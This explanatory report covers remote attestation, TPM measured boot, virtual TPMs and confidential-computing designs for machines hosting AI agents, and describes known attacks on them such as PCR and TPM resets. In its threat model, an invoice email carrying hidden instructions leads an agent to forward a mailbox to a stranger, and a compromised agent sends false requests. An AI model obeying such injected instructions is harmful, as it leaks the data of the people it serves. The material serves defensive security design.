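# Hardware-rooted attestation and confidential computing for AI agent hosts: what they guarantee and how far they are adopted

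## What an agent's host is and what attestation has to prove

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. It reads inputs, decides what to do next, calls other software and keeps notes between sessions. The agent host is the physical or virtual machine that holds this program, its memory and its credentials, whether or not the language model also runs there. In remote attestation, the host sends signed measurements of its software to a remote party, which uses them to judge what the host is running. Confidential computing protects data while a program is processing it by running the program in an isolated area that the machine's other software cannot read or alter. Both techniques are meant to let someone entrust a secret to a computer that someone else controls.

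Agents need secrets to do their work, and companies often supply them carelessly. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys (strings that grant access to a service), and the rest let agents use credentials meant for people.

### The mailbox token

Suppose a company rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider and runs an agent on it. Every few minutes the agent opens the accounts department's mailbox, picks out the invoices and files them in the bookkeeping system. To open the mailbox it needs a token, a string of characters that the mail server accepts in place of a password. Anyone with a copy of the token can read the mail, so the company keeps the token with a key broker, a service that releases a secret only to a machine whose attestation it has accepted. When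 the virtual machine starts, the agent requests the token, and the broker has to decide whether to release it.

On an ordinary machine, giving the token to the agent also exposes it to several other parties. The operating system can read the memory of every program it runs, including the token, and so can an intruder with administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, runs beneath the operating system. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao note that the host traditionally has unlimited access to its guests' data.

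Cloud staff can use that access. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives the example of a rogue employee or partner who reads and writes a customer's memory at run time, or changes the customer's software before it starts. Someone with physical access to the server can also tap the wiring between its components. Other tenants, meaning customers whose virtual machines share the same hardware, start without any of these powers. But they may learn some information about each other's work through side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses, and a tenant that breaks out of its own virtual machine may gain an administrator's powers.

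Ordinary encryption does not close this gap. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from an industry body, distinguishes data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in memory, during processing), and notes that protection for the first two is already common. The company can encrypt the disk that stores the token, but the agent cannot log in with an encrypted token, so the machine has to decrypt it first, and from then on both the token and the disk's key are in memory. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects the token on its way to the mail server, but the virtual machine holds the token unencrypted before sending it. Because the agent checks the mailbox every few minutes, the token is almost always in memory.

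The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* warns that unauthorised people may modify data, as well as read it, while it is being processed in the cloud. They may also modify the program. As Reshetova and Bilbao explain, the host normally supplies the firmware, bootloader and kernel with which a guest starts. A hostile host could therefore boot a version of the company's system that works normally but sends each new token to a second address. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), which presents Omega, a platform for running agents in protected virtual machines, lists launching a compromised virtual machine and directly accessing memory among the attacks a cloud provider could carry out.

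*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey from Imperial College London, argues that an attacker with enough privilege at a lower layer of the system can bypass software defenses such as prompt filters, output classifiers and sandboxes. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without exposing it, but the survey puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, too much for interactive work with large models.

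A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the agent run in a part of the rented machine that the provider's software cannot read. Before sending anything, the broker still needs evidence that the machine requesting the token has a TEE and is running the right program inside it. A TPM, a separate security chip, can provide evidence of what a machine booted, but it does not shield the machine's memory.

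### What makes an attestation report valid

The evidence relies on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits (32 bytes) in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of software or configuration that the machine records before running it, so a 32-byte measurement can identify an operating system of several gigabytes.

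A signer creates a digital signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds and the underlying mathematics is sound, the holder of the private key signed the message and nobody has altered it since. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether today's attestation signatures are affected, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute.

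A public key by itself does not show whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates can form a chain. The processor's manufacturer signs a certificate for an intermediate key, that key signs a certificate for the key inside one processor, and the processor's key signs the report. Someone who has stored only the manufacturer's root key can check every link.

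A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checking party generates for a single exchange, and the machine has to include it in the report it signs. An attacker who recorded a good report last month cannot pass it off as new, because it contains last month's number.

In a TEE, the hardware puts these pieces together. As ANSSI describes it, the report contains measurements of the running workload, details such as the processor model and firmware version, and a signature from a key that the hardware protects. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, reduces the checking to three questions:

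- Does the signature lead back to the manufacturer's certificate?
- Does the measurement match a reference value, that is, a measurement known in advance to belong to acceptable software?
- Is the nonce fresh?

A report that passes all three checks is valid, but the broker must still determine whether it can safely send the token.

### Who gives evidence and who judges it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for these exchanges. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three main roles. The attester, here the agent's virtual machine, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the key broker, uses the result to decide what the attester may have or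 do.

The verifier cannot judge from the evidence alone. An endorser, usually the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign properly, for example through a certificate for its signing key. A reference value provider supplies the measurements of acceptable software. In the mailbox case, the company's developers would supply the correct hash of the agent, and the processor maker or the cloud provider would supply the correct hashes of the firmware.

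One organisation can fill several of these roles. The company could run the verifier and the broker as a single service. It could also use the cloud provider's verifier, in which case the provider would be judging its own machines.

The broker can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the background-check model, the virtual machine sends its evidence to the broker, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets a result back. In the passport model, the virtual machine sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to the broker. It can show the same result to the bookkeeping system later, which saves work, but the result will be older by then. A nonce shows that the machine signed the evidence after the nonce was created, but the measurements in that evidence may date from a boot weeks earlier.

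On either route, the verifier has a policy for appraising evidence, and the relying party has its own policy for acting on the results, which is to refuse by default. The broker may have to require more than good hardware and good software. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The same problem arises with the mailbox, because a stranger could rent an identical machine, boot an identical copy of the agent and obtain an equally valid report. The broker therefore also needs a way to recognise the company's machine.

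### Four attackers

Whether the token is safe depends on the attacker. Forough and colleagues define four classes of attacker, and the table shows how each applies to the mailbox.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the attacker might try |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker | No privileged software, only inputs such as documents and messages | Email an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent (prompt injection) |
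| Compromised co-tenant | Another workload on the same cloud hardware | Infer the agent's secrets from timing or from contention for memory |
| Malicious infrastructure operator | The hypervisor, the cloud's management systems and the hardware configuration | Copy the token out of memory, or boot an altered version of the agent |
| Compromised agent | Another agent in the same workflow | Send the invoice agent a false request under a genuine identity |

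Confidential computing exists to stop attacks by the infrastructure operator. According to the survey, it also gives meaningful but incomplete protection against co-tenants. For example, a flaw called LeftoverLocals let one customer reconstruct another's conversation with a language model from data left behind in a shared graphics processor. If an agent is compromised, attestation can at least establish which software is sending the messages. Attestation does little against the external attacker's invoice, because the agent reads the invoice inside the protected area, as it should, and may then send the mail out through its own tools.

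The survey by Forough and colleagues lists the four classes of attacker in order of increasing strength. That ranking is hard to accept for the last class, the compromised agent, which has no control over the hardware and is dangerous because other agents act on what it sends them. The operator class is very broad. ANSSI separates an administrator who attacks through software from an attacker with physical access to the server, and adds the manufacturer and its supply chain, where someone might obtain the keys stored in the hardware. The survey counts both an administrator at a keyboard and a technician with a probe on the memory bus as operators, yet a defence may stop one and fail against the other.

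All of this concerns secrecy and integrity. The host can always deny the virtual machine resources or shut it down, and Reshetova and Bilbao exclude such denial of service from their threat model.

### From a valid report to a released token

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice that someone makes about it. A valid report is evidence of trustworthiness. The broker needs six premises to get from that evidence to the decision to release the token. Each premise could fail in a way that loses the company its mail even though the report is valid.

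1. **The signing key belongs to genuine hardware, and nobody has extracted it.** A thief with a copy of the key could sign any measurement on any computer, and the certificate chain would still check out.

2. **The measurement covers everything that shapes what runs.** Suppose that the machine measures the operating system and the agent's code, but the agent loads its instructions afterwards from an unmeasured file. Whoever can edit that file can change what the agent does without changing the hash.

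3. **The verifier knows which measurements are good.** A hash reveals nothing about the quality of the software behind it. Someone has to connect the hash to a particular program, find that program acceptable and keep the list up to date as new versions appear.

4. **The connection ends inside the measured machine.** An attacker could obtain a valid report from a sound machine and relay it to the broker over a connection that ends somewhere else. The broker would then check one computer and send the token to another.

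5. **The isolation holds against the attacker in question.** The right program may be running on the right chip while someone reads its memory anyway. This premise has no single answer, because a barrier that keeps out a neighbouring tenant may not keep out the owner of the building.

6. **The measured program, run faithfully, does what the relying party wants.** The agent may be exactly the one the company approved, and still forward the whole mailbox to a stranger because an email told it to.

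Therefore the broker can release the token.

The first five premises together support the intermediate conclusion that the token will reach the program the company approved, and that the attacker in question cannot take it from there or change the program. The sixth premise is about the program itself, and a signature on a hash is no evidence for that premise. Otsuka and colleagues similarly say that, in general, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

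Forough and colleagues state four trust assumptions that cover much of what the six premises cover. They assume that the hardware and its attestation mechanisms behave as specified, that the measured code is the code the relying party intends to trust, that the standard cryptography is unbroken, and that the verifier checks results, freshness and policy correctly before releasing secrets. They call these assumptions conventional in the literature on TEEs and add that the guarantees weaken wherever one of them fails. The six premises are more specific because the failures call for different remedies. For example, the manufacturer has to revoke a leaked signing key, while the company can correct an out-of-date list of reference values itself.

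## Machine identity and measured boot with a TPM

The key broker in the mailbox example has to identify the company's machine and determine what it booted. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can supply evidence of both. It is a small, slow security processor, either a separate chip on the motherboard (a discrete TPM) or a function inside the processor package (a firmware TPM). It holds private keys that it can use but does not release, and it has registers that record the boot. It cannot inspect the computer it sits in, and Garrett explains in *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*, a talk for Linux developers, that it has only the information that the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system send it.

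### Two keys in one chip

Every TPM comes with an endorsement key (EK), a key pair that belongs to that one chip. The manufacturer normally issues a certificate for its public half. The usual kind of EK can only decrypt, so the machine has the TPM create another key pair, the attestation key (AK), to sign reports. The verifier then faces a problem, because anyone could create a signing key in ordinary software and call it an AK. An exchange known as credential activation settles the matter:

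1. The machine sends the verifier its EK certificate and the public half of the AK.
2. The verifier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's root key. It then generates a random secret and encrypts it to the EK, in a package that also names the AK.
3. The machine passes the package to its TPM, which releases the secret only if it holds both the EK and the named AK.
4. The machine returns the secret, and the verifier accepts the AK.

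An impostor with a copy of the EK certificate fails the exchange, because the certificate contains only the public key. Pairing a genuine EK with an AK made in software also fails, because the EK's chip does not hold that AK. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes the exchange as a transfer of trust from the EK to the AK. The AK can then certify other keys in the same chip.

Credential activation does not reveal which firmware the TPM is running, and that firmware may have known flaws. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, offers an alternative in *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025). The verifier encrypts a temporary key to the EK, and the TPM imports that key and uses it to certify the AK. The TPM includes its firmware version in every such certification, so the verifier can reject TPMs with flawed firmware.

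### A name from the manufacturer or from the owner

The EK identifies a TPM chip, but the broker needs to identify the machine that contains it. The EK certificate deliberately contains nothing about the device around the TPM, according to *Attestation Security*, the documentation of the open-source attestation system Keylime. A machine registers with Keylime under an identifier that is random or chosen by the user, and by default Keylime does not check whose machine it is. The company would have to keep its own record of which EK belongs to which machine.

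A device identity (DevID) is a key and certificate that identify a whole device. The device's maker can install one at the factory (an IDevID), or the owner can issue one later (an LDevID).

| | Endorsement key | IDevID | LDevID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the certificate | TPM manufacturer | Device manufacturer | Owner |
| What it identifies | The chip | The device, for example by serial number | The machine, under a name the owner chooses |
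| Can the owner replace it? | No | No | Yes |
| Work for the owner | Record which chip is in which machine | Obtain and check the maker's certificates | Issue and install a certificate on every machine |

SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, the manual of a commercial identity product, describes how a server checks an LDevID. The machine's AK certifies that the DevID key is in the same chip, the DevID key signs a fresh nonce, and credential activation ties the AK to the EK. The DevID's private key may sit in a file on the disk, but only the TPM that encrypted it can decrypt it, so a stolen copy is useless on another machine. For the mailbox, an LDevID distinguishes the company's machine from an identical one rented by a stranger, whose TPM may be just as genuine but has no certificate from the company.

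### Recording the boot step by step

In measured boot, each component hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. The firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. The TPM stores the results in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which return to their starting values when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a boot register. It can only extend the register:

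PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means that the two values are joined end to end.

In a toy version with two-digit numbers, H joins the two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, and the measurements are 41 for the firmware, 17 for the bootloader and 68 for the kernel.

| Boot | After the first stage | After the second | Final value |
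|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (41, 17, 68) | 0041 → 41 | 4117 → 43 | 4368 → **03** |
| Altered bootloader (41, 18, 68) | 0041 → 41 | 4118 → 44 | 4468 → **06** |
| Bootloader and kernel swapped (41, 68, 17) | 0041 → 41 | 4168 → 94 | 9417 → **08** |

Changing one stage changes the final value even though the kernel is the same, and changing the order of the stages also changes it. The toy hash is too weak for real use because an intruder could restore the normal value. After the altered boot ends at 06, the intruder could extend the register with 82. The remainder of 0682 is 3, so the register would again hold the normal value. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number with SHA-256.

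A real machine spreads the record over several registers. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) lists PCR 0 as covering the firmware, PCR 4 the boot manager and PCR 7 the secure boot policy, with PCRs 8 to 15 for the operating system. Garrett notes that on Linux, the GRUB bootloader measures the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line, among other things.

Nothing earlier in the chain measures the first component, so an attacker who replaces it can send the TPM the hash of good firmware and then run something else. Garrett (2023, blogging as mjg59) argues in *Roots of Trust are difficult* that the processor must therefore record its own boot policy, including the signing key it trusts, before it runs any code that someone could change. By his reading, Intel's Boot Guard did this at the time, but he found no public evidence that AMD's Platform Secure Boot did.

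### Quotes and sealed keys

To report the record, the TPM uses the AK to sign the PCR values together with the verifier's nonce, producing a quote. The machine sends the quote with an event log, which lists the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the extend operations from the log and checks that they produce the signed values. If they do, nobody has removed or altered an entry. The verifier can then compare each entry with reference values, though vendors often don't publish these.

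The TPM does not check who is extending a register. Keylime warns that any program on the system can therefore add entries to the end of a log but cannot remove earlier ones.

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tried these checks on a TPM emulated in software. One register held a stand-in measurement for the agent's model, and the quote also covered a hash of the agent's action record. The checking program accepted a fresh quote from the good state and rejected a quote with a changed model measurement, an old quote sent in answer to a new nonce, and a forged action record attached to a genuine quote. Because the TPM was emulated, the experiment tests the protocol's logic, not the strength of any hardware.

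Sealing uses the same registers without a remote verifier. The TPM encrypts a secret and will decrypt it only when chosen PCRs hold chosen values. Disk encryption tools, including Microsoft's BitLocker, often work this way. The company could seal the encryption key for the disk that holds the mailbox token, and a thief who started the machine from another operating system would then get neither the key nor the token. But if the seal depends on the kernel's hash, a legitimate kernel update also locks the disk unless the company reseals the key in advance. A seal to PCR 7, which BitLocker uses, depends on who signed the bootloader rather than on its exact hash, so it survives more updates but also lets more software unlock the disk.

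It is easy to confuse four functions that a machine with a TPM may combine:

- **Secure boot** refuses to start software that lacks an accepted signature.
- **Measured boot** records whatever starts, good or bad, and blocks nothing.
- **Attestation** reports the record to a remote party, which decides what to do about it.
- **Key storage** keeps a private key from being copied, no matter what software is running.

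Secure boot alone gives the broker little evidence of what a machine booted. A compromised operating system can falsely report that secure boot is on. Attackers have also booted machines with old, vulnerable bootloaders whose signatures were still valid, and revoking the signing keys would stop many systems from booting, according to Keylime. A verifier that has the bootloader's hash can reject just the old version.

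### Resetting the record

A TPM's record is reliable only if the PCRs can't be reset without resetting the whole machine. In 2018, Han and colleagues found a way around this on some computers. An attacker with full control of the software could put the machine to sleep so that the TPM lost its state, then extend the cleared registers with good measurements copied from an earlier log. Fixing this required firmware patches from each hardware maker.

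Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, showed that physical access is still enough to defeat a discrete TPM. On two computers, they reset the chip while the machine kept running, reconstructed the boot record of an untouched Windows system, and had the TPM release the disk key. The attack took about ten minutes. Encrypting the traffic between the TPM and the processor does not prevent it, but using a firmware TPM does, because there is no separate chip to reset. Requiring a PIN also prevents the attack but is poorly suited to a server that has to restart unattended, so the firmware TPM looks like the better choice for most agent hosts.

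Neither attack extracts the TPM's own signing key. The genuine key still signs the quote, as the argument for releasing the token assumes, but the quote is false because the signed record is forged.

### From a chip to an agent process

The broker deals with a program, and a TPM identifies a machine. Workload-identity systems connect the two. SPIFFE is a specification for naming programs, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. SPIRE runs a helper program on each machine. Its documentation calls this helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, and "node daemon" is a less confusing name. With a TPM, the invoice agent would get its credential as follows:

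1. The node daemon proves the machine's identity to the SPIRE server, using the DevID exchange described above.
2. The invoice agent asks the node daemon for a credential. According to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), this interface is unauthenticated by design, which spares administrators from giving every program a starting secret.
3. The node daemon asks the operating system or the container platform who is calling. Otsuka and colleagues list the properties it can check, such as the Unix user, the Kubernetes service account and the hash of the container image.
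4. If the properties match an entry that an administrator has registered, the invoice agent receives a short-lived certificate or token with its name in it, which it can show to the broker.

Only the exchange between the node daemon and the server involves the TPM. Every later step depends on ordinary software: the kernel's identification of the calling process, the node daemon, the server and the administrator's entries. An intruder who controls the kernel can make any process look like the invoice agent.

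The proofs in SPIRL's DevID exchange establish which machine is making the request but not what it booted, because none of them includes a quote of the PCRs. A SPIFFE name can also be issued without a TPM. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists the TPM method alongside cloud providers' identity tokens and one-time join tokens. A broker that treats these methods differently has to know which one the server used. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* describes one option, which is to include the chip's fingerprint in the name.

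SPIRE works best inside one company. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that SPIRE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure, while agents often have to work across organisations that do not share that control.

### Checking files after boot

Measured boot ends when the operating system takes over, and the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the record. IMA hashes the programs and other files selected by its policy when they are run or opened, adds each hash to a list and extends a PCR. Keylime collects the list with regular quotes and checks it against the files the owner allows. If a machine fails the check, Keylime can trigger revocation of its keys.

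In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran a script that was not on the allowlist, and Keylime detected the violation in under a second. This method suits an invoice agent that runs a fixed set of programs, but a coding agent writes and runs new scripts all day, and each one would register as a violation.

Even on a stable machine, the method raises false alarms and misses attacks. *PRA-TLS* (2026) reports a study by Ruffin and colleagues which found that unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms and identified five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection. Some gaps come from the policy. For example, the sample policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* excludes several special file systems from IMA's measurements. IMA also records a file as it was when accessed, and the file may have changed since. As *PDRIMA* (2025)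 points out, IMA and its extensions all depend on a correct kernel, because the kernel does the measuring.

### Malware after boot and a hijacked process

A malicious invoice might exploit a bug in the agent's PDF reader after the machine has booted correctly. The boot PCRs still hold good values, so a quote with a fresh nonce passes every check. If the malware saves a program to disk and runs it, IMA will probably record the program's hash, and Keylime can raise an alarm. But IMA does not measure malicious code that stays in the PDF reader's memory, because that code is never written to a file. From there, it may be able to read the token.

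The malware cannot copy the DevID key, but it may still be able to act as the company's machine elsewhere. If the hijacked process has permission to use the TPM, it can request a signature, and the TPM will produce a genuine one. Ganesan (2026) notes in *Agent Authenticator* that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature.

Storing a key in a TPM still limits the damage. In one 2025 attack that Ganesan cites, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and a thief can use such stolen tokens from anywhere. If the key is in a TPM, the attacker can use it only through the infected machine and loses access when the owner cleans that machine. The mailbox token is a string in memory, so a copy works as well as the original unless the mail server also requires a signature from the TPM's key.

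Ganesan proposes putting a separate program between the agent and the key. The program would sign only for processes it had launched, and it would ask a person to use another device to approve risky actions. The design has not been built, and Ganesan concedes that an intruder with administrator rights would defeat the check on processes. Ganesan's assurance scale ranks a key in a TPM below a key in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code.

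### Proposals for TPM-anchored agent identities

Several people have proposed TPM-based identity systems for AI agents. The proposals below are Internet-Drafts by individuals, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which have no formal standing as standards.

The most developed proposal is Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026, revised in October), which would give each agent a permanent identifier in one global registry. At the highest assurance level, every identity needs its own physical TPM or security token, and a device that has backed one identity can never back another. This is meant to make fake identities expensive. In *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification*, an earlier draft from March that has since expired, Drake put the cost at roughly $20 to $2,000 per identity, compared with almost nothing for software keys. That draft let one device register with several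 independent issuers. The October version prevents this with the single registry, but makes the system dependent on one operator.

The scheme's permanent hardware fingerprint also lets recipients track a device across everything it sends, so the March draft advises against using it for personal email. A dishonest registrar could pass off software keys as hardware keys, and Drake acknowledges that the registry alone could not detect this. The October draft states that malware on the legitimate host may be able to use the protected key and act as the same agent.

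*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) describes a protocol meant to show which model and policy an agent is running, as well as which chip it is using. The agent would prove, without disclosing its configuration, that the configuration's hash matches an approved value. According to the April version, the protocol does not detect prompt injection or the replacement of a model after enrolment.

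Drake's rule of one TPM per identity is awkward for the cloud, where one server may host hundreds of agents. The company's invoice agent could not reach the top level because the October draft bars virtual TPMs from it, and the agent runs on a rented virtual machine, whose TPM is usually software.

### What a virtual TPM rests on

Even a physical TPM does not hide the agent's memory from whoever operates the machine. It protects its own keys and registers, but the agent runs on the main processor and keeps its data in ordinary memory. When the TPM unseals the disk key, it releases the key to the operating system, and the hypervisor can then copy it from memory along with the mailbox token. Preventing this requires memory isolation enforced by the processor.

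A virtual TPM (vTPM) is a program that behaves like a TPM, so that many virtual machines on one server can each have their own. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines, describes vTPMs as more exposed than physical TPMs because the hypervisor has to manage them. According to Keylime, no programme certifies vTPMs, and most hypervisors' vTPMs no longer have a chain of trust that starts in hardware. The customer has to take the cloud provider's word that the vTPM works correctly and trust the provider's entire infrastructure.

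Such a vTPM is still useful against an outsider who tampers with the virtual machine's bootloader. The company first needs to confirm that it is dealing with the right vTPM. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers download the endorsement key of a particular machine's vTPM. The evidence is circular against a malicious operator, because the operator controls the program that produces it.

One solution is to run the vTPM inside a TEE. The processor then attests the vTPM's code, and the vTPM records the boot as usual. *CCxTrust* (2024) describes an existing design of this kind, SVSM, which aims to make it unnecessary for customers to trust the cloud provider. SVSM's vTPM is temporary, so it cannot keep a key sealed for the next boot. *CCxTrust* proposes a version that preserves the vTPM's state.

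Two problems remain, according to Keylime. First, a hostile hypervisor might clone a virtual machine and its vTPM and mix up their messages, so the verifier has to tie each quote to a specific instance. Second, many cloud providers have kept a component of their own in the chain of trust. On Azure, for example, the security of the layer that contains the vTPM depends on a feature of Microsoft's hypervisor.

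## Confidential computing on processors and GPUs

With confidential computing, the processor keeps the hypervisor from reading the mailbox token in memory, which a TPM cannot do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) uses the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, which requires the computation to run in a hardware-based, attested TEE. The TEE therefore has to isolate the program and prove that it does so.

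### What isolation and attestation are worth alone

If the provider's processors could isolate virtual machines but could not prove it, a company that ordered a protected machine could not tell whether it had received one, because the agent would start and work the same way on an unprotected machine. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's technology, points out that customers use attestation to check whether the provider turned the feature on and installed the latest firmware fixes. Without attestation, an operator who wanted the token could start an ordinary virtual machine and wait for the broker to send the token to it. Isolation alone still helps somewhat if the provider is honest, because it keeps the token out of crash dumps and away from anyone who later breaks into the hypervisor.

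A TPM has the opposite weakness: the broker gets a true account of what booted, but nothing protects the token after its release.

### Where the boundary lies

The designs differ mainly in how much software they put inside the protected area. A smaller area means less code in the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly and contain nothing malicious for the guarantee to hold. But it requires more work from developers.

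Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, a part of one program's memory that neither the operating system nor the rest of the program can read. Forough and colleagues call this the narrowest boundary of the designs they compare. The company could put only the code that handles the token in an enclave and leave the PDF reader outside. However, enclave code cannot call the operating system directly, so it has to use code outside the enclave for every file and network connection and treat the results as possibly hostile. This makes SGX awkward, but not impossible, to use for an agent built from dozens of libraries. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a confidential service for running language models, cites a Python program that runs models inside SGX enclaves.

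A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that the processor isolates from the hypervisor. The main versions are AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Existing programs run in one without recompilation, so it suits the invoice agent better. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which includes the virtual machine's own operating system, so an attacker who takes over that operating system through a malicious invoice is already inside the boundary.

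AWS Nitro Enclaves instead rely on AWS's hypervisor for isolation. A customer splits off some of the processor cores and memory of its own virtual machine to form a second one, with no disk, no outside network connection and no way to log in. Even an administrator of the original machine cannot read the enclave's memory. Nitro Enclaves can therefore protect the token from an intruder in the company's own virtual machine. But because AWS controls the hypervisor and signs the attestation, the company has only AWS's word that AWS itself can't read the token.

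AWS's assurance has some support. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed its Nitro system to give its operators no access, promises this in its service terms, and had a third party check the design. The contract and audit may well satisfy the company, but they differ from evidence signed by an independent chip maker. *OpenPcc* argues that the party running a service must not also vouch for it, and criticises Apple's and Google's private AI services on this ground. Nitro Enclaves fail the same standard when the attacker is AWS.

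| Design | What the boundary encloses | Trusted computing base, besides the hardware | Who certifies the signing key | Whom the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The enclave's code, Intel's microcode and signing software | Intel | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | All privileged software in the virtual machine, AMD's firmware | AMD | AMD |
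| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | All privileged software in the virtual machine, Intel's TDX module and signing software | Intel | Intel |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine (a "realm") | All privileged software in the realm, the monitor that manages realms, device firmware | The chip or device maker | Arm, the chip maker and the firmware's supplier |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own | The enclave's software, AWS's hypervisor | AWS | AWS |
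| NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode | A graphics processor and its memory | NVIDIA's firmware, the driver in the confidential VM | NVIDIA | NVIDIA and the main processor's maker |

In every row, the customer also has to trust whoever wrote the software inside the boundary.

### Encrypting the memory

SEV-SNP is a good example because AMD publishes its interface. Each processor contains a security processor, a separate microcontroller that runs AMD-signed firmware and manages the encryption keys. Each virtual machine gets its own random key when it starts. The memory controller encrypts data as it writes to the memory chips and decrypts it as it reads it back, so a hypervisor that reads the agent's memory gets only ciphertext. Data inside the processor is unencrypted, and the processor keeps each virtual machine's cached data separate by tagging it with the machine's number.

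The encryption is deterministic. It depends on the memory address, so the same value produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But if the agent writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same. Someone who can watch the ciphertext can tell when a value changes and when it changes back, and researchers have built attacks that use this.

Using a fresh random number for every write would hide the repetition, but the machine would have to store that number and fetch it again for every read. AMD's firmware specification (January 2025) uses this method for pages (blocks of memory, usually 4,096 bytes) that the hypervisor moves out of memory. The firmware stores an 8-byte number for each such page, plus a 16-byte tag that exposes any alteration. Those 24 bytes add little to a page. But a processor reads and writes memory in units of 64 bytes, and adding 24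 bytes to each would take up 37.5% more memory and slow down every access. AMD's later processors can instead hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and the company using the virtual machine can refuse to run it without this option.

### Checking who owns each page

Encryption does not prevent a hypervisor from overwriting what it cannot read. Suppose that the agent records in memory that it has filed an invoice. A hypervisor that had saved the earlier ciphertext of that page could put it back, and the agent would file the invoice again. SEV-SNP prevents this with a reverse map table, which holds a 16-byte entry for every page of memory (about 4 GB on a server with 1 TB). It works as follows:

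1. The hypervisor assigns a page to the virtual machine with a special processor instruction. The table records which machine owns the page and at what address the machine should see it. The hypervisor can no longer write to the page.
2. The virtual machine accepts the page with another instruction, which marks the entry as validated. The hypervisor can clear this mark but cannot set it.
3. When software uses the page, the processor compares the owner and the address with the table. If they don't match, it blocks the access.

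To restore the old ciphertext, the hypervisor would first have to take the page back, which clears the mark. The agent's virtual machine would then get an error instead of the old data. The address check also prevents the hypervisor from swapping two of the machine's pages.

The table controls access through the processor, so it does not stop someone who tampers with the memory's wiring. In a presentation for AMD, Singh lists such physical attacks and some side channels among the things SEV-SNP does not cover.

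### Launching a confidential VM

The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, but it has to do so through the security processor, which records what it loads:

1. The hypervisor opens the launch and passes on the company's policy for the machine. The firmware starts a running hash, the launch digest.
2. The hypervisor supplies the first pages of code and data, usually the virtual machine's boot firmware. The security processor adds each page to the digest and encrypts it with the machine's key. Nothing in these pages is secret, since the hypervisor has just supplied them.
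3. The security processor adds a page of keys that the virtual machine will use to exchange encrypted messages with it. The hypervisor carries these messages but cannot read or alter them undetected.
4. The hypervisor closes the launch, and the digest becomes the machine's measurement. The company can supply a signed block containing the digest it expects, which the firmware compares with the real one.

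One launch page, which describes the processor's features to the virtual machine, has weaker protection. The hypervisor supplies its contents, and *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the firmware checks these values against its rules but does not measure them. The virtual machine's kernel therefore has to use the checked page at every stage of the boot, or a hypervisor could give it false values.

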